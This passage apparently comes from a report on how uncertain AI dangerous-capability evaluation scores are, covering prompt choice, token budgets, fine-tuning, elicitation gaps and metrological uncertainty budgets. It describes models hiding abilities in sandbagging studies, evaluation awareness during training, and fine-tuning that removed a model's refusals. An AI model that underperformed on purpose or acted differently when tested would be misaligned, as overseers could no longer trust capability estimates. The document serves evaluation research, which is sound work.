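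Other theories define capability differently. Item response theory, which underlies many standardised tests, infers ability after allowing for the difficulty of the questions, as NIST's mixed model does. Jo and Wilson applied four theories to seven small open-weight models, using reworded versions of two benchmarks. One model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a higher inferred ability on the task with harder questions. Ranking the models by accuracy and by inferred ability gave mostly similar results, so the choice of theory may matter more for a threshold than for a ranking. Jo and Wilson want evaluators to publish an "Evaluation Card" that specifies what a higher score means and which factors they averaged over or held fixed.

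### Average, best and fixed prompts

In measurement science, the measurand is the quantity that a measurement is meant to determine. A capability test can have at least three measurands: the score with one specified prompt, the average score over a family of prompts, and the score with the best prompt. Suppose two models take a very large test with five prompts, and the threshold is 60%.

| Model | Standard prompt | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Average | Best |
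|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 54% | 58% | 56% | 67% | 58% | 67% |
| B | 62% | 57% | 58% | 56% | 57% | 58% | 62% |

With the standard prompt, model B leads and is the only one to reach the threshold. On average, the two models tie below it. With the best prompt, both reach it and model A leads. These differences are not measurement error, because the three columns measure different things.

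A fixed prompt suits comparisons between models and is easy to rerun. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used the built-in multiple-choice method of Inspect, AISI's testing software, without worked examples. The *Beam Model Technical Report* uses the multiple-response format that SecureBio recommends for the Virology Capabilities Test. To check such a score, an auditor needs the details required to rerun the test, including the system prompt, any worked examples and the rule for reading the answer. The auditor also needs to know when the evaluators chose the prompt. If prompts shift the score with a standard deviation of 3 points, a developer who tried ten and published the lowest result would report a score about 4.6 points below the average across prompts.

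An average suits claims about ordinary use if the family of prompts resembles what ordinary users write. *CTFusion* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 solved 7.1% of challenges in five live hacking competitions, averaged over all the paper's combinations of prompt and agent software. An attacker would use the combination that works best, and the average doesn't reveal that combination's score. To check an average, an auditor needs the definition of the family, the weight of each prompt, the sampling method, and the result for each question with each prompt. Publishing only the average and its standard error would hide a prompt like the fifth one for model A.

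Performance with the best prompt is the natural quantity to measure for a claim that a model can't provide dangerous help, because a determined user will look for that prompt. Evaluators have to specify whether they mean the best single prompt for the whole test or the best wording for each question. The 99.2% that Thakur and colleagues report for Phi-4 allows a different wording for each problem, and a user could achieve it only by recognising the correct answer when it appeared.

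Choosing the prompt with the highest score also favors lucky scores. If five prompts are equally good and each score has an independent random error of 3 points, the highest will be about 3.5 points too high on average. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another. An auditor then needs every prompt the evaluators tried, the questions they used to choose among them, and the chosen prompt's score on the second set. With these, the auditor can rerun the chosen prompt and try others. If a new prompt scores higher, and fresh questions confirm the result, the published figure was too low.

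## Elicitation effort and the upper limit of a capability

Testers can improve more than the prompt when they try to bring out what a model can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists other methods: giving the model tools such as a command line or internet access, using agent software to guide it through repeated steps, having several copies of a model criticise one another's work, and generating several answers and keeping the best. Testers can also train the model further or let it use more tokens. AISI calls elicitation part science and part craft, because methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. It compares the possible gains to those from training with 5 to 20 times as much computing power.

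### What larger token budgets add

When an agent being tested uses up its token budget, the attempt counts as a failure even if the model was making progress. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how scores grow with the token budget. They gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks. When a run grew too long for the model to read at once, the software replaced the earlier parts with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers, and in half of the runs the software reported whether each one was correct.

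The table gives the average gain over the six models. Where published budgets vary, the gain starts from the largest of them.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
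| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points amounts to about 1.4 problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the usual budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on those two benchmarks rose by about 25% when the budget went from 1 million to 10 million tokens. An auditor who reads that extra tokens added little therefore needs to know the token budget at which the comparison started.

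Feedback also affected the gain, which on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points when the model received feedback on whether it was right and 8.3 points when it didn't. Even without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct, though someone who didn't know the answer couldn't have picked out that submission. Counting only the first or the last submission lowered the success rate on most of the benchmarks. This is less of a concern for hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether an exploit has worked.

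The clearest signs that ordinary token budgets are too small also come from hacking tests. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* presented experiments by AISI and the security company Irregular. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

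According to AISI, the number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows with the time a skilled human would take, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1. A task 20 times as long therefore needs roughly 8 to 20 times as many tokens, and a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. No model finished "The Last Ones", the simulated network that would take a human about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

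Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increases AISI's estimate of the strongest current models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite was 12 hours when AISI described it in May 2026. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so testing with the same cap understates newer models' abilities more. For models released over the past year, the fitted trend in horizons is about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

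### Fine-tuning and agent software

Further training can bring out abilities that no prompt elicits. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried this on gpt-oss before OpenAI published the model's weights, which anyone could then download and retrain. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing. They trained the model to stop refusing requests, then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges.

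The biology version improved substantially on many tests. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, it outscored the human experts, while the ordinary model scored zero because it refused to answer. The biology version still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues also had several copies of the model answer each question and took the most common answer, but this didn't raise scores on the two biology tests they tried.

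Fine-tuning raised hacking scores much less. Wallace and colleagues kept the professional-level challenges out of the training, and the score on them rose slightly but stayed within the confidence interval of the original model's score. They label these intervals 95%, but the method they describe takes the 5th and 95th percentiles, which gives a 90% interval. It also resamples only attempts at the same challenges, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty from the choice of challenges. Other methods, including further training on successful examples and choosing the best of several proposed actions, added at most four points.

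The difference may exist because the original model never refused the hacking tasks, so anti-refusal training had nothing to remove, and because web browsing rarely helped it solve them. A small gain could also mean that the method was weak. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their agent software simple, and that restoring biology documents filtered out of the original training might have produced a larger gain.

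Changes to agent software have sometimes produced far larger gains. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) cites a set of hacking challenges on which success rose from at most 40% to 92% after five weeks of work. It attributes both scores to OpenAI's GPT-4o, but its source for the 40% dates from 2023, before GPT-4o existed, so part of the gain probably came from using a newer model. The Naptime result is a cleaner comparison because the model stayed the same: GPT-4 Turbo's first-attempt score went from 5% to 71%.

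### The lower-bound argument

A decision to release a model depends on what a capable user could get from it, but a test shows only what the testers got. More effort can raise the score, and no level of effort is known to be the maximum. An interval around the score holds the effort fixed, so it does not bound the capability. For example, if GPT-4 Turbo's 5% had come from 100 independent tasks, the 95% interval would have run from about 2% to 11%, far below 71%.

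Barnett and Thiergart (2024) note in *Declare and Justify* that a developer worried about misuse needs to elicit more capability from a model than an attacker could, but doesn't need to find the model's absolute limit. That may be possible if the testers can fine-tune the model and switch off its safety training while the public has only monitored access. The advantage disappears if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. When the concern is a model causing harm autonomously, the limit doesn't depend on a human user's skill, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify a claim that testers have elicited the model's full capability.

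When people repeat a test result, they can easily lose the distinction between how a model performed on the test and what it is capable of. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is a claim about a testing configuration. Without that description, "the model can't do this" means that one combination of model, prompt, software and budget didn't do it.

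Theory also supports the premise that no known level of elicitation effort is the maximum. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) concludes from a formal model that behavioural tests can give a lower bound on a capability, but no upper bound unless the AI system cooperates. In the formal model, a system that withholds an ability can behave exactly like one that lacks it. The result does not estimate how often real systems withhold abilities.

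Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can tell whether elicitation was optimal. This objection applies most to a quick test with one prompt. A long attempt by a skilled team, with fine-tuning and a large budget, is better evidence of a capability's upper limit, though it guarantees nothing. The strength of that evidence depends on how often later teams have beaten such attempts and by how much. The gains described above range from 0.3 to 66 points.

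*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that governance should look beyond restrictions on the model, but it concedes that the elicitation gap is also the best case for restricting access. If a developer can't put an upper limit on what others will get from a model, limiting who can use it is a rational precaution.

### Why the error runs mainly one way

Most of the errors described in earlier sections can push a score either up or down, but incomplete elicitation can only push it down, because testers can discard changes that don't help. If a new tool makes the model perform worse, they go back to the old setup, so trying more methods could have raised the final score but not lowered it.

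The exception is overfitting, in which testers adapt the protocol to the test's specific questions. They might notice that a model keeps failing three tasks because it lacks a certain program, then install that program and add a hint about when to use it. The score on those tasks rises, but the model may do no better on new ones.

As with choosing a prompt, the remedy is to use separate tasks for development and final scoring. METR's (2024) evaluation procedure does this. Wallace and colleagues did the same with their hacking challenges and also blocked websites that contained solutions.

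The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* suggests that testers use two to five questions for free exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. The Network treats these shares as a rule of thumb, since the number of questions in each set matters more. But if testers hold out 25 of 100 questions for the final score, the standard error of a 50% score is 10 percentage points, compared with 5 if they scored all 100. A developer with few questions must therefore choose between a wider interval and a higher risk of overfitting.

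### Curves of score against effort

Testers can respond to the lower-bound argument by measuring how the score changes with effort. If the score stops rising, more effort of the same kind probably won't help much. AISI treats a score that is still rising as a lower bound, and is working on a "minimum informative budget", the point at which extra tokens no longer let a model solve new tasks.

To decide whether a curve has flattened, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the largest budget, y(cap), with the score at half that budget:

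g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2).

The growth rate g is the recent gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens. Growth counts as weak if g is below 1, meaning the last doubling of tokens added less than 0.3 points. On AISI's hacking challenges, all ten models were still above this threshold at 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens.

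The rule is very sensitive when a test is small. The hacking set has 355 attempts per model (71 tasks with five attempts each), so one extra success adds 0.28 percentage points. Two extra successes in the last doubling are enough for a curve to count as still rising. FrontierMath has 60 attempts under each feedback condition, so a single late success adds 1.7 percentage points. An auditor should check both the label and the number of attempts that succeeded late in the run.

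A flat curve also covers only one kind of effort. McFadyen and colleagues caution that different agent software, tools or ways of dividing the tokens might still bring larger gains. For instance, spreading the budget over several short attempts worked best on question-answering tests where the model had no computer environment.

A curve that is still rising can also show how much a higher score might cost. AISI gives the example of a hypothetical model that succeeds on 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If each doubling of the token budget adds the same amount, about 5.4 percentage points, reaching 50% would take around 660 million tokens per attempt. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. If costs grew in proportion, an attempt with 660 million tokens would cost about $130, which many attackers could afford. This calculation assumes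 that the trend continues well beyond the tested range, and AISI is still developing methods for such forecasts.

Outsiders can verify much of this reply. If the developer publishes how many tokens each attempt took to succeed, an auditor can recompute the whole curve up to the largest budget without running anything. To extend the curve, the auditor needs the tasks, the software and access to the model. At AISI's average cost, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would come to roughly $3,600 per model.

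### Independent teams

A single team may overlook a method that another would try. Petrov and Volkov, of the research group Palisade, tested this in March 2025 by opening two hacking competitions to AI agents. In the first, seven agents solved between 14 and 19 of 20 challenges. Based on trials of one of their own agents, the organisers had expected AI to solve about half of the challenges they chose.

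The second competition had 62 challenges. The best agent, from an outside team, solved 20 (32%), while Palisade's three agents solved 5, 3 and 2. About two-thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with another machine, and Palisade had not designed its software for that. If Palisade had tested only its own agents, it would have reported a solve rate of at most 8%. The comparison is between whole agents, so differences in the underlying models may explain part of the gap.

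Results from a competition are still only a lower bound on the capability. Teams may share blind spots, and the people with the best methods may not enter. Palisade invited nine companies that build hacking agents, and none accepted, although one other company entered on its own initiative. The first competition was also too easy to show how much extra effort helped. One team had spent about 500 hours on its agent and another had spent 17, and both solved 19 challenges.

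If a competing team gets a higher score, an outsider can readily verify it by rerunning the team's agent, and one such score is enough to show that the earlier estimate was too low. If no team improves on the score, the auditor needs to know who took part, how long they worked, and what access they had. Open competitions also suit tests of hacking better than tests of biology, where the questions may be hazardous. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* argues for funding independent groups to do the elicitation that a developer can't do alone.

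### Models with a hidden capability

Researchers can check elicitation methods by training a model to hide an ability that they know how to restore. They then know what score good elicitation should produce and can see which methods reach it.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, had one team prepare a mixture of ordinary models and models that hid abilities, for another team to examine. Better prompts did not reliably bring out the hidden abilities. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every model that was hiding an ability. The same training sometimes raised the scores of ordinary models too, so a higher score isn't proof that a model was hiding an ability. This hardly matters for estimating capability, because the higher score is the better estimate in either case.

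The result is less certain to hold for other models. Taylor and colleagues found that training on different tasks did not work, whereas the earlier *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that a few good demonstrations were often enough, even from a restricted domain. A method's success may therefore depend on how the researchers hid the ability. Taylor and colleagues built all the hiding models for their main exercise from one base model, and warn that such models may be easier to elicit than ones that underperform for other reasons. The method also needs a correct demonstration, which testers can't supply for a task that no person or model has yet done.

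Taylor and colleagues released their models, so outsiders can rerun the methods on them. This verifies the methods, but doesn't show that a developer applied them competently to a new model or that they worked on that model. To check this, an auditor would need permission to train the new model or detailed records of the developer's training runs.

Outside such experiments, a model may recognise that it is being tested or may underperform. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental OpenAI training run.

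### Safety margins below the threshold

A developer can also accept that its score understates the capability and act before the score reaches the threshold. If the threshold is 60%, the developer might adopt stronger safeguards at 45%. That margin would be enough as long as better elicitation added no more than 15 points.

The margin is hard to choose. Fifteen points would have covered the average gains from larger budgets on all five of McFadyen and colleagues' benchmarks, though not necessarily the gains for every model. It would have covered less than a quarter of the gain from Naptime. On AISI's hypothetical curve, a user with about seven times the testers' token budget would use up the whole margin even without a better method. The margin also has to be large enough for as long as people use the model, and they may discover new techniques after release. Developers who have published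 the weights can't take them back if that happens.

Some developers define the margin by an easier "precursor" ability instead of a score, and act when a model shows this ability, which should appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap between the two may be smaller than expected, or both may appear at once. A better elicitation method could also improve both together, leaving no warning period. They wrote about developers' policies from 2023 and 2024, but the objection applies to any margin of this kind.

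A comparison with an earlier model can also serve as a margin. Wallace and colleagues reported that the retrained gpt-oss scored below OpenAI's o3 on average, and that OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold. They had retrained gpt-oss but not o3, which makes the comparison a conservative test of whether gpt-oss is weaker. But the conclusion that gpt-oss is below the threshold depends on the judgement about o3, so any elicitation gap in o3's evaluation would weaken that conclusion too.

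An outsider can verify that a developer set a margin before testing and that the score fell below it. Deciding whether the margin is wide enough requires a judgement about elicitation effort that nobody has made yet. An auditor can show that the margin was too narrow by finding an elicitation method that raises the score past it, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

### What the International Network asks evaluators to document

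The International Network's guidance asks evaluators to record every change they make to the protocol, why they made it and how it affected the results. They should also record the settings they tried and discarded, and explain why they chose the final ones. The guidance is part of the Network's continuing work on best practice, and AISI reported on 23 July 2026 that members had met in Seoul for this work.

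Such a log would let an auditor see how many setups the testers tried, whether the score was still rising when they stopped, and whether they worked equally hard on two models they later compared. The Network also asks evaluators to document how they divided the questions between tuning and final scoring, so an auditor can check for overfitting.

Several other items affect how much ability a test can bring out:

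- the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before answering;
- any known details of how the provider ran the model, because different providers may run the same model with different capabilities;
- whether safeguards were on, and any attempts to bypass them, with their observed effects;
- any remarks by the model that it was being evaluated, with a discussion of how this might affect the result.

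The Network adds that the absence of such remarks doesn't rule out that the model recognised the test.

The guidance covers automated tests of models, such as multiple-choice and open-ended questions. It leaves out human uplift studies and detailed advice on agents, although it says that many of its practices apply to agents too. For both topics, it refers evaluators to other documents, including NIST's and METR's. Extra tokens and better software have raised hacking scores most in agent tests, so an evaluator could follow the guidance in full and still have no standard for recording the choices that matter most in those tests. The guidance also sets no minimum amount of effort and leaves open what evaluators with few resources should do first.

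Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators make developers state explicitly that they assume their elicitation was adequate, justify that assumption, and submit the justification to outside experts. If the experts found the justification inadequate, the developer could not use the test to argue that its model was safe.

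## Uncertainty budgets

Metrology, the science of measurement, has a standard format for reporting uncertainty, called an uncertainty budget. It lists every source of uncertainty in a measurement, its size, how the evaluators found that size, and how they combined the sources into a total. For a dangerous-capability score, the budget could cover question sampling, grading, prompt wording and perhaps elicitation.

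The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which represents eight international organisations, publishes the field's vocabulary. In entry 2.33, JCGM defines an uncertainty budget as a statement of a measurement uncertainty, its components, and "their calculation and combination". A budget should include:

- the measurement model, which is the formula that turns the inputs into the result;
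- the estimate and uncertainty of each input;
- the covariances, which describe how errors in different inputs vary together;
- the shape of the probability distribution assumed for each input;
- the degrees of freedom, which reflect how much data lies behind each uncertainty;
- the type of evaluation, A or B;
- any coverage factor, the multiplier that turns the total into an interval.

*An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (Piano, 2026) describes the usual layout of an uncertainty budget as a table that organises all the significant sources of uncertainty. An example table from NIST (2019) has columns for each component's source, type of evaluation and typical distribution.

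The rules for the calculation come from JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a guide for a broad range of measurements. Under the guide, a laboratory should list all the components of uncertainty, document how it evaluated each one, and present the analysis so that someone else can repeat it. It should also consider whether its result could be updated if new information appeared. An auditor who disagrees with one row of such a budget can replace that row and recalculate the total.

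A measurement begins with a definition of the measurand, the quantity to be measured. The guide's example is a steel bar about one metre long. A laboratory must specify the temperature and pressure if it wants the bar's length to the nearest micrometre, but not if it wants it to the nearest millimetre. Similarly, if the choice of tools can move a model's score by ten points, evaluators who want an answer accurate to two points must specify the tools.

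### Type A and Type B evaluation

A Type A evaluation estimates uncertainty by statistical analysis of repeated observations, such as by calculating the standard error of a test score. A Type B evaluation uses any other information, such as earlier measurements or a manufacturer's specifications. The examples in JCGM's *Type B evaluation of measurement uncertainty* include limits deduced from personal experience. Both methods express uncertainty as a standard deviation, called the standard uncertainty.

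The labels describe how someone found the uncertainty, not what kind of error it is. Metrologists used to sort errors into random and systematic ones, but the same error can be random in one measurement and systematic in the next. For example, if experts check an automated grader on 200 answers, their estimate of its error rate depends partly on chance. If evaluators then use that estimate to correct every later score, any error in the estimate shifts all those scores in the same direction.

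A Type B evaluation based on sound judgement may be just as reliable as a Type A one. JCGM points out that a standard deviation calculated from ten observations is itself uncertain by about 24%.

Evaluators have to specify what their range means before they can convert a judgement into a standard uncertainty. Suppose they write that the choice of prompt could move a score by "±6 points". The table shows the standard uncertainty for five readings of that phrase, using the rules in NIST's *Type B Evaluation of Standard Uncertainty*.

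| Meaning of "±6 points" | Calculation | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Firm limits, with values near the middle more likely (triangular) | 6/√6 | 2.4 points |
| A bell curve with a 95% chance of lying within the range | 6/1.96 | 3.1 points |
| Firm limits, with every value between them equally likely (uniform) | 6/√3 | 3.5 points |
| A bell curve with a two-in-three chance of lying within the range | 6 | 6.0 points |
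| A bell curve with an even chance of lying within the range | 1.48 × 6 | 8.9 points |

The largest figure is more than three times the smallest. An auditor who knows only that the evaluators allowed ±6 points for prompts can't reproduce their total uncertainty.

### Combining the components

If the errors are independent, the combined standard uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squares:

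u = √(u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²).

This rule, called root-sum-of-squares, gives a smaller total than simple addition because independent errors partly cancel. It also assumes that a one-point change in any input changes the result by one point. Otherwise, evaluators first multiply each uncertainty by a sensitivity coefficient, which is the change in the result per unit change in the input. In the earlier example of a strict automated grader, the corrected score is (raw score − 5) / 0.8, so one point of uncertainty in the raw score becomes 1.25 points in the corrected score.

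When two errors are correlated, the sum under the square root needs an extra covariance term, 2ru₁u₂, where r is the correlation between them (again with sensitivity coefficients of 1). JCGM gives the example of ten resistors that a laboratory calibrates against the same standard, which has an uncertainty of 0.1 ohms, and then connects in series. If the ten errors were independent, the uncertainty in the total resistance would be 0.32 ohms, but because they all come from the same standard, the correct figure is 1 ohm.

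Averaging scores across AI tests does not reduce a bias that comes from a shared grader. Suppose evaluators average the scores from ten tests, and one automated grader adds the same unknown bias to each, with a standard uncertainty of 2 points. The average is still uncertain by 2 points. Treating the ten errors as independent would give about 0.6 points.

The last step is to multiply the combined standard uncertainty by a coverage factor, k. If the possible values roughly follow a bell curve and the estimate is based on enough data, k = 2 gives an interval with a level of confidence of about 95%, and k = 3 gives about 99%. Evaluators should always report k, so that readers can recover the standard uncertainty and use it in other calculations. JCGM doesn't call the interval a confidence interval if any component of the uncertainty comes from a Type B evaluation, because the interval then depends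 partly on judgement.

### A worked budget

In an invented example, a model answers 62 of 100 questions correctly, and the threshold is 70%. The evaluators identify three sources of uncertainty.

| Source | Type | Basis | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sampling | A | √(0.62 × 0.38/100) | 4.9 points |
| Grading | A | Experts regraded a sample of answers | 2.0 points |
| Prompt wording | B | Judged limits of ±6 points, treated as uniform | 3.5 points |
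| **Combined** | | Root sum of squares | **6.3 points** |
| **Interval half-width** | | k = 2 | **12.6 points** |

The result is 62% ± 12.6 percentage points, or about 49% to 75%. This interval includes the threshold, so the test cannot determine whether the model reaches it.

The experts found no overall bias in the grading. If they had, the evaluators would have corrected the score and included the correction's uncertainty in the budget, as NIST and JCGM recommend.

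The rule squares each component, so the largest ones dominate the total. Question sampling accounts for 60% of the combined variance, prompt wording for 30% and grading for 10%. Perfect grading would reduce the combined uncertainty only from 6.3 to 6.0 points. An auditor with little time should therefore check the question sampling and prompt wording first.

The auditor can check the sampling row from the count of correct answers and the grading row from the experts' results. The prompt row rests on a judgement, but the auditor can test it by running other prompts. If several reasonable prompts move the score by 10 points, the limits of ±6 were too narrow. The auditor can also try another reading of the range. The five readings in the earlier table give combined uncertainties from 5.8 to 10.3 points.

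It is harder to check whether the prompt and grading errors are independent. They may be correlated if some prompts lead the model to answer in a style that the graders misjudge. With a correlation of 0.5, the combined uncertainty rises to 6.8 points. To estimate the correlation, the auditor would need expert grades for answers to several prompts.

A second team can test the budget as a whole. JCGM recommends comparing the variation that laboratories observe with the variation their budgets predict, counting only the components that could have contributed. Suppose the second team uses 100 new questions and its own prompt, but the same grading method. The grading error is then the same in both scores and cancels in the difference. The difference should have a standard deviation of √2 × √(4.9² + 3.5²), or about 8.5 points, so the two scores should lie within about 17 points of each other 95%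 of the time. A larger difference would suggest that the budget omits or understates a component. The test is weak because an error of 10 points could easily go unnoticed.

### Adding an elicitation gap

The three rows describe how well the test measured the model under the evaluators' own setup. The evaluators might also allow for better elicitation. Say they judge that it could add 0 to 16 points, with every value equally likely. The midpoint is 8, so the estimate rises from 62 to 70. The new row has a standard uncertainty of 8/√3, or 4.6 points, which raises the combined uncertainty to 7.8. If they assume 0 to 4 points instead, the estimate is 64 and the combined uncertainty is 6.4.

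Metrologists often decide whether a measured quantity falls within a limit, such as the permitted level of mercury in water. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) explains that the resulting category comes with a conformance probability. For a capability limit of 70%, this is the probability that the model's capability is below 70%, assuming the uncertainty budget is correct.

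| Questions | Assumed gap | Estimate | Combined uncertainty | Interval (k = 2) | Probability of being below 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No row | 62% | 6.3 points | 49% to 75% | 90% |
| 100 | 0 to 4 points | 64% | 6.4 points | 51% to 77% | 83% |
| 100 | 0 to 16 points | 70% | 7.8 points | 54% to 86% | 50% |
| 400 | 0 to 16 points | 70% | 6.6 points | 57% to 83% | 50% |

Quadrupling the number of questions would halve the sampling uncertainty, but it would leave the estimate unchanged and reduce the combined uncertainty only from 7.8 to 6.6 points. Even with unlimited questions, the combined uncertainty would be 6.1 points.

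If the developer compares its best estimate with the threshold, the outcome depends on the assumed upper limit of the gap. The estimate is below the threshold with a limit of 4 points and exactly at it with a limit of 16. If the developer requires the whole interval to lie below 70%, the model fails in every row of the table, but the assumed limit could still change the outcome for other scores. For example, if the model had scored 50% on 400 questions, the interval would have ended at about 62% with a gap of 0 to 4 points and at about 71% with a gap of 0 to 16.

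An auditor can check every step except the upper limit of 4 or 16 points. As with a developer's safety margin, the auditor may be able to show that the limit is too low, but can't confirm that it is high enough.

### Whether a judged gap belongs in the budget

One argument for including the row is that omitting it gives the same result as assuming a gap of exactly zero, which is hard to defend given the history of elicitation. The row shows what gap was assumed and lets readers work out which assumptions would change the conclusion. Each extra point on the upper limit raises the estimate by half a point, so the estimate reaches the threshold when the limit is 16. An auditor who thinks 20 is more realistic can quickly recalculate the estimate.

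Metrology also permits this kind of row, since Type B evaluation allows scientific judgement and the guide recognises that an incomplete definition of the measurand can itself be a component of uncertainty. But the guide says it is prudent to collect more data when a component based on judged limits contributes significantly. In the example with 400 questions, the elicitation row makes up about half of the combined variance. Collecting more data on it would mean more work on elicitation, so evaluators could at least use the budget to decide where to focus their effort.

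The first objection to the elicitation row is that it assumes a different measurand (the quantity being measured) from the prompt row. The prompt row allows for errors in both directions, which makes sense if evaluators want the average score over reasonable prompts. The elicitation row can only raise the score, which makes sense if they want the best score anyone could get. The combined budget therefore mixes two quantities, and it may count the benefit of a better prompt twice. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) argues that the attributes people try to measure in AI, including capability, are at best "partially overlapping or ill-defined". Adding a row to the budget doesn't make the definition of capability any clearer.

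There is also no agreed limit on the gap. NIST's rule for a uniform distribution applies when the chance of a value outside the limits is practically zero. Nobody can claim that for a limit of 16 points, because the Naptime project raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on one hacking test by 66 points. The only indisputable limit in the example is 38 points, because a score can't exceed 100%. Using that limit gives an estimate of 81 ± 25, an interval that extends past 100% and includes nearly every score of interest.

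The midpoint rule also raises the capability estimate when evaluators know less about a gap that can go only one way, because they will choose a wider range. They have no evidence that a gap of 15 points is as likely as a gap of 1. If they assume instead that small gaps are more likely, with the probability falling steadily to zero at 16 points, the estimate drops from 70% to about 67% without any new data. A developer that wants to release its model has a reason to choose a narrower range or a distribution that makes small gaps more likely.

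A combined figure can look better founded than it is, because a reader who sees 70 ± 15.6 can't tell that eight of the 70 points are guesswork. JCGM warns against confusing evaluating uncertainty with setting a safety limit, and an allowance for methods that nobody has found yet is closer to a safety limit.

These objections are weaker if the evaluators define the measurand more narrowly, for example as the score that a specified team could reach in three months with a specified budget. They could then give such a team several earlier models and record how much the team raised each model's score. Suppose the gains for five models were 3, 5, 6, 10 and 11 points. The average gain is 7 points, and the standard uncertainty for the next model's gain is about 3.7. The uncertainty budget would then give 69 ± 14.6. An auditor could check the five gains, but would still have to judge whether the new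 model resembles the older ones. AISI's finding that newer models gain more from extra tokens is a reason to doubt that it does.

### Reporting the gap separately

Without such data, it is better to leave the gap out of the total and report it beside the budget. There is a precedent in metrology, where laboratories have reported the voltage of certain electronic standards relative to an agreed value of a physical constant. One such standard in JCGM's guide has a relative uncertainty of 2 parts in 100 million on that basis, but the uncertainty is 20 times larger in ordinary volts because the constant itself is uncertain. The laboratory can honestly report the smaller figure as long as it specifies the convention. Evaluators can likewise report 62 ± 12.6 as the score under a stated level of elicitation, and treat the gap between that score and the model's full capability as a separate problem.

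Evaluators can report the gap as a bound. In the example, they could write that the model can score at least 52%, with a one-sided 95% limit, and that they have not established an upper limit. This is accurate, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to release the model.

Scenarios are more useful for that decision. A gap of 4 points would put the estimate at 66%, a gap of 8 at 70%, and a gap of 16 at 78%, each with the same ±12.6. The evaluators don't have to assign probabilities to these cases. The most informative figure is the 8-point gap, at which the estimate reaches the threshold. An auditor can compare it with earlier test results. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, larger token budgets alone added an average of about 12 points on two benchmarks and less than 2 points on the other three. How plausible an 8-point gap is therefore depends on which of those benchmarks the dangerous-capability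 test most resembles.

Scenarios can also mislead. For example, a developer could stop at a gap of 4 points and call that its worst case. Publishing the break-even gap as well prevents this, because readers can see what the developer left out.

### Published budgets and the nearest proposals

Two searches of research preprints and one general web search found no published dangerous-capability evaluation with a full uncertainty budget. The searches did not cover the text of developers' model reports, which may contain one. Perrier wrote in 2025 that AI evaluation as a whole "has little in the way of metrology". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists metrology for AI risk as a research priority and argues that better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins.

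Bilson and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK's National Physical Laboratory, note that JCGM's guide deals with quantities and not with unordered categories, such as the outputs of a program that classifies images. The guide's rules can apply to a percentage score, which is a quantity, but they don't directly apply to an expert panel's judgement that a model has met a threshold defined in words.

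Some published work contains parts of an uncertainty budget. Messing's formula divides a score's variance among questions, prompts and repeated runs, and METR's sensitivity analysis gives the effect of each modelling choice on its time horizons. Neither includes an estimate of the elicitation gap. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons that tests whether AI systems give unsafe responses, names three major sources of uncertainty in its scores: the sample of prompts, errors by the automated evaluator, and random variation in the responses. It identifies evaluator error as the largest one observed so far and shows how that error affects a system's grade, but it doesn't give sizes for the other two.

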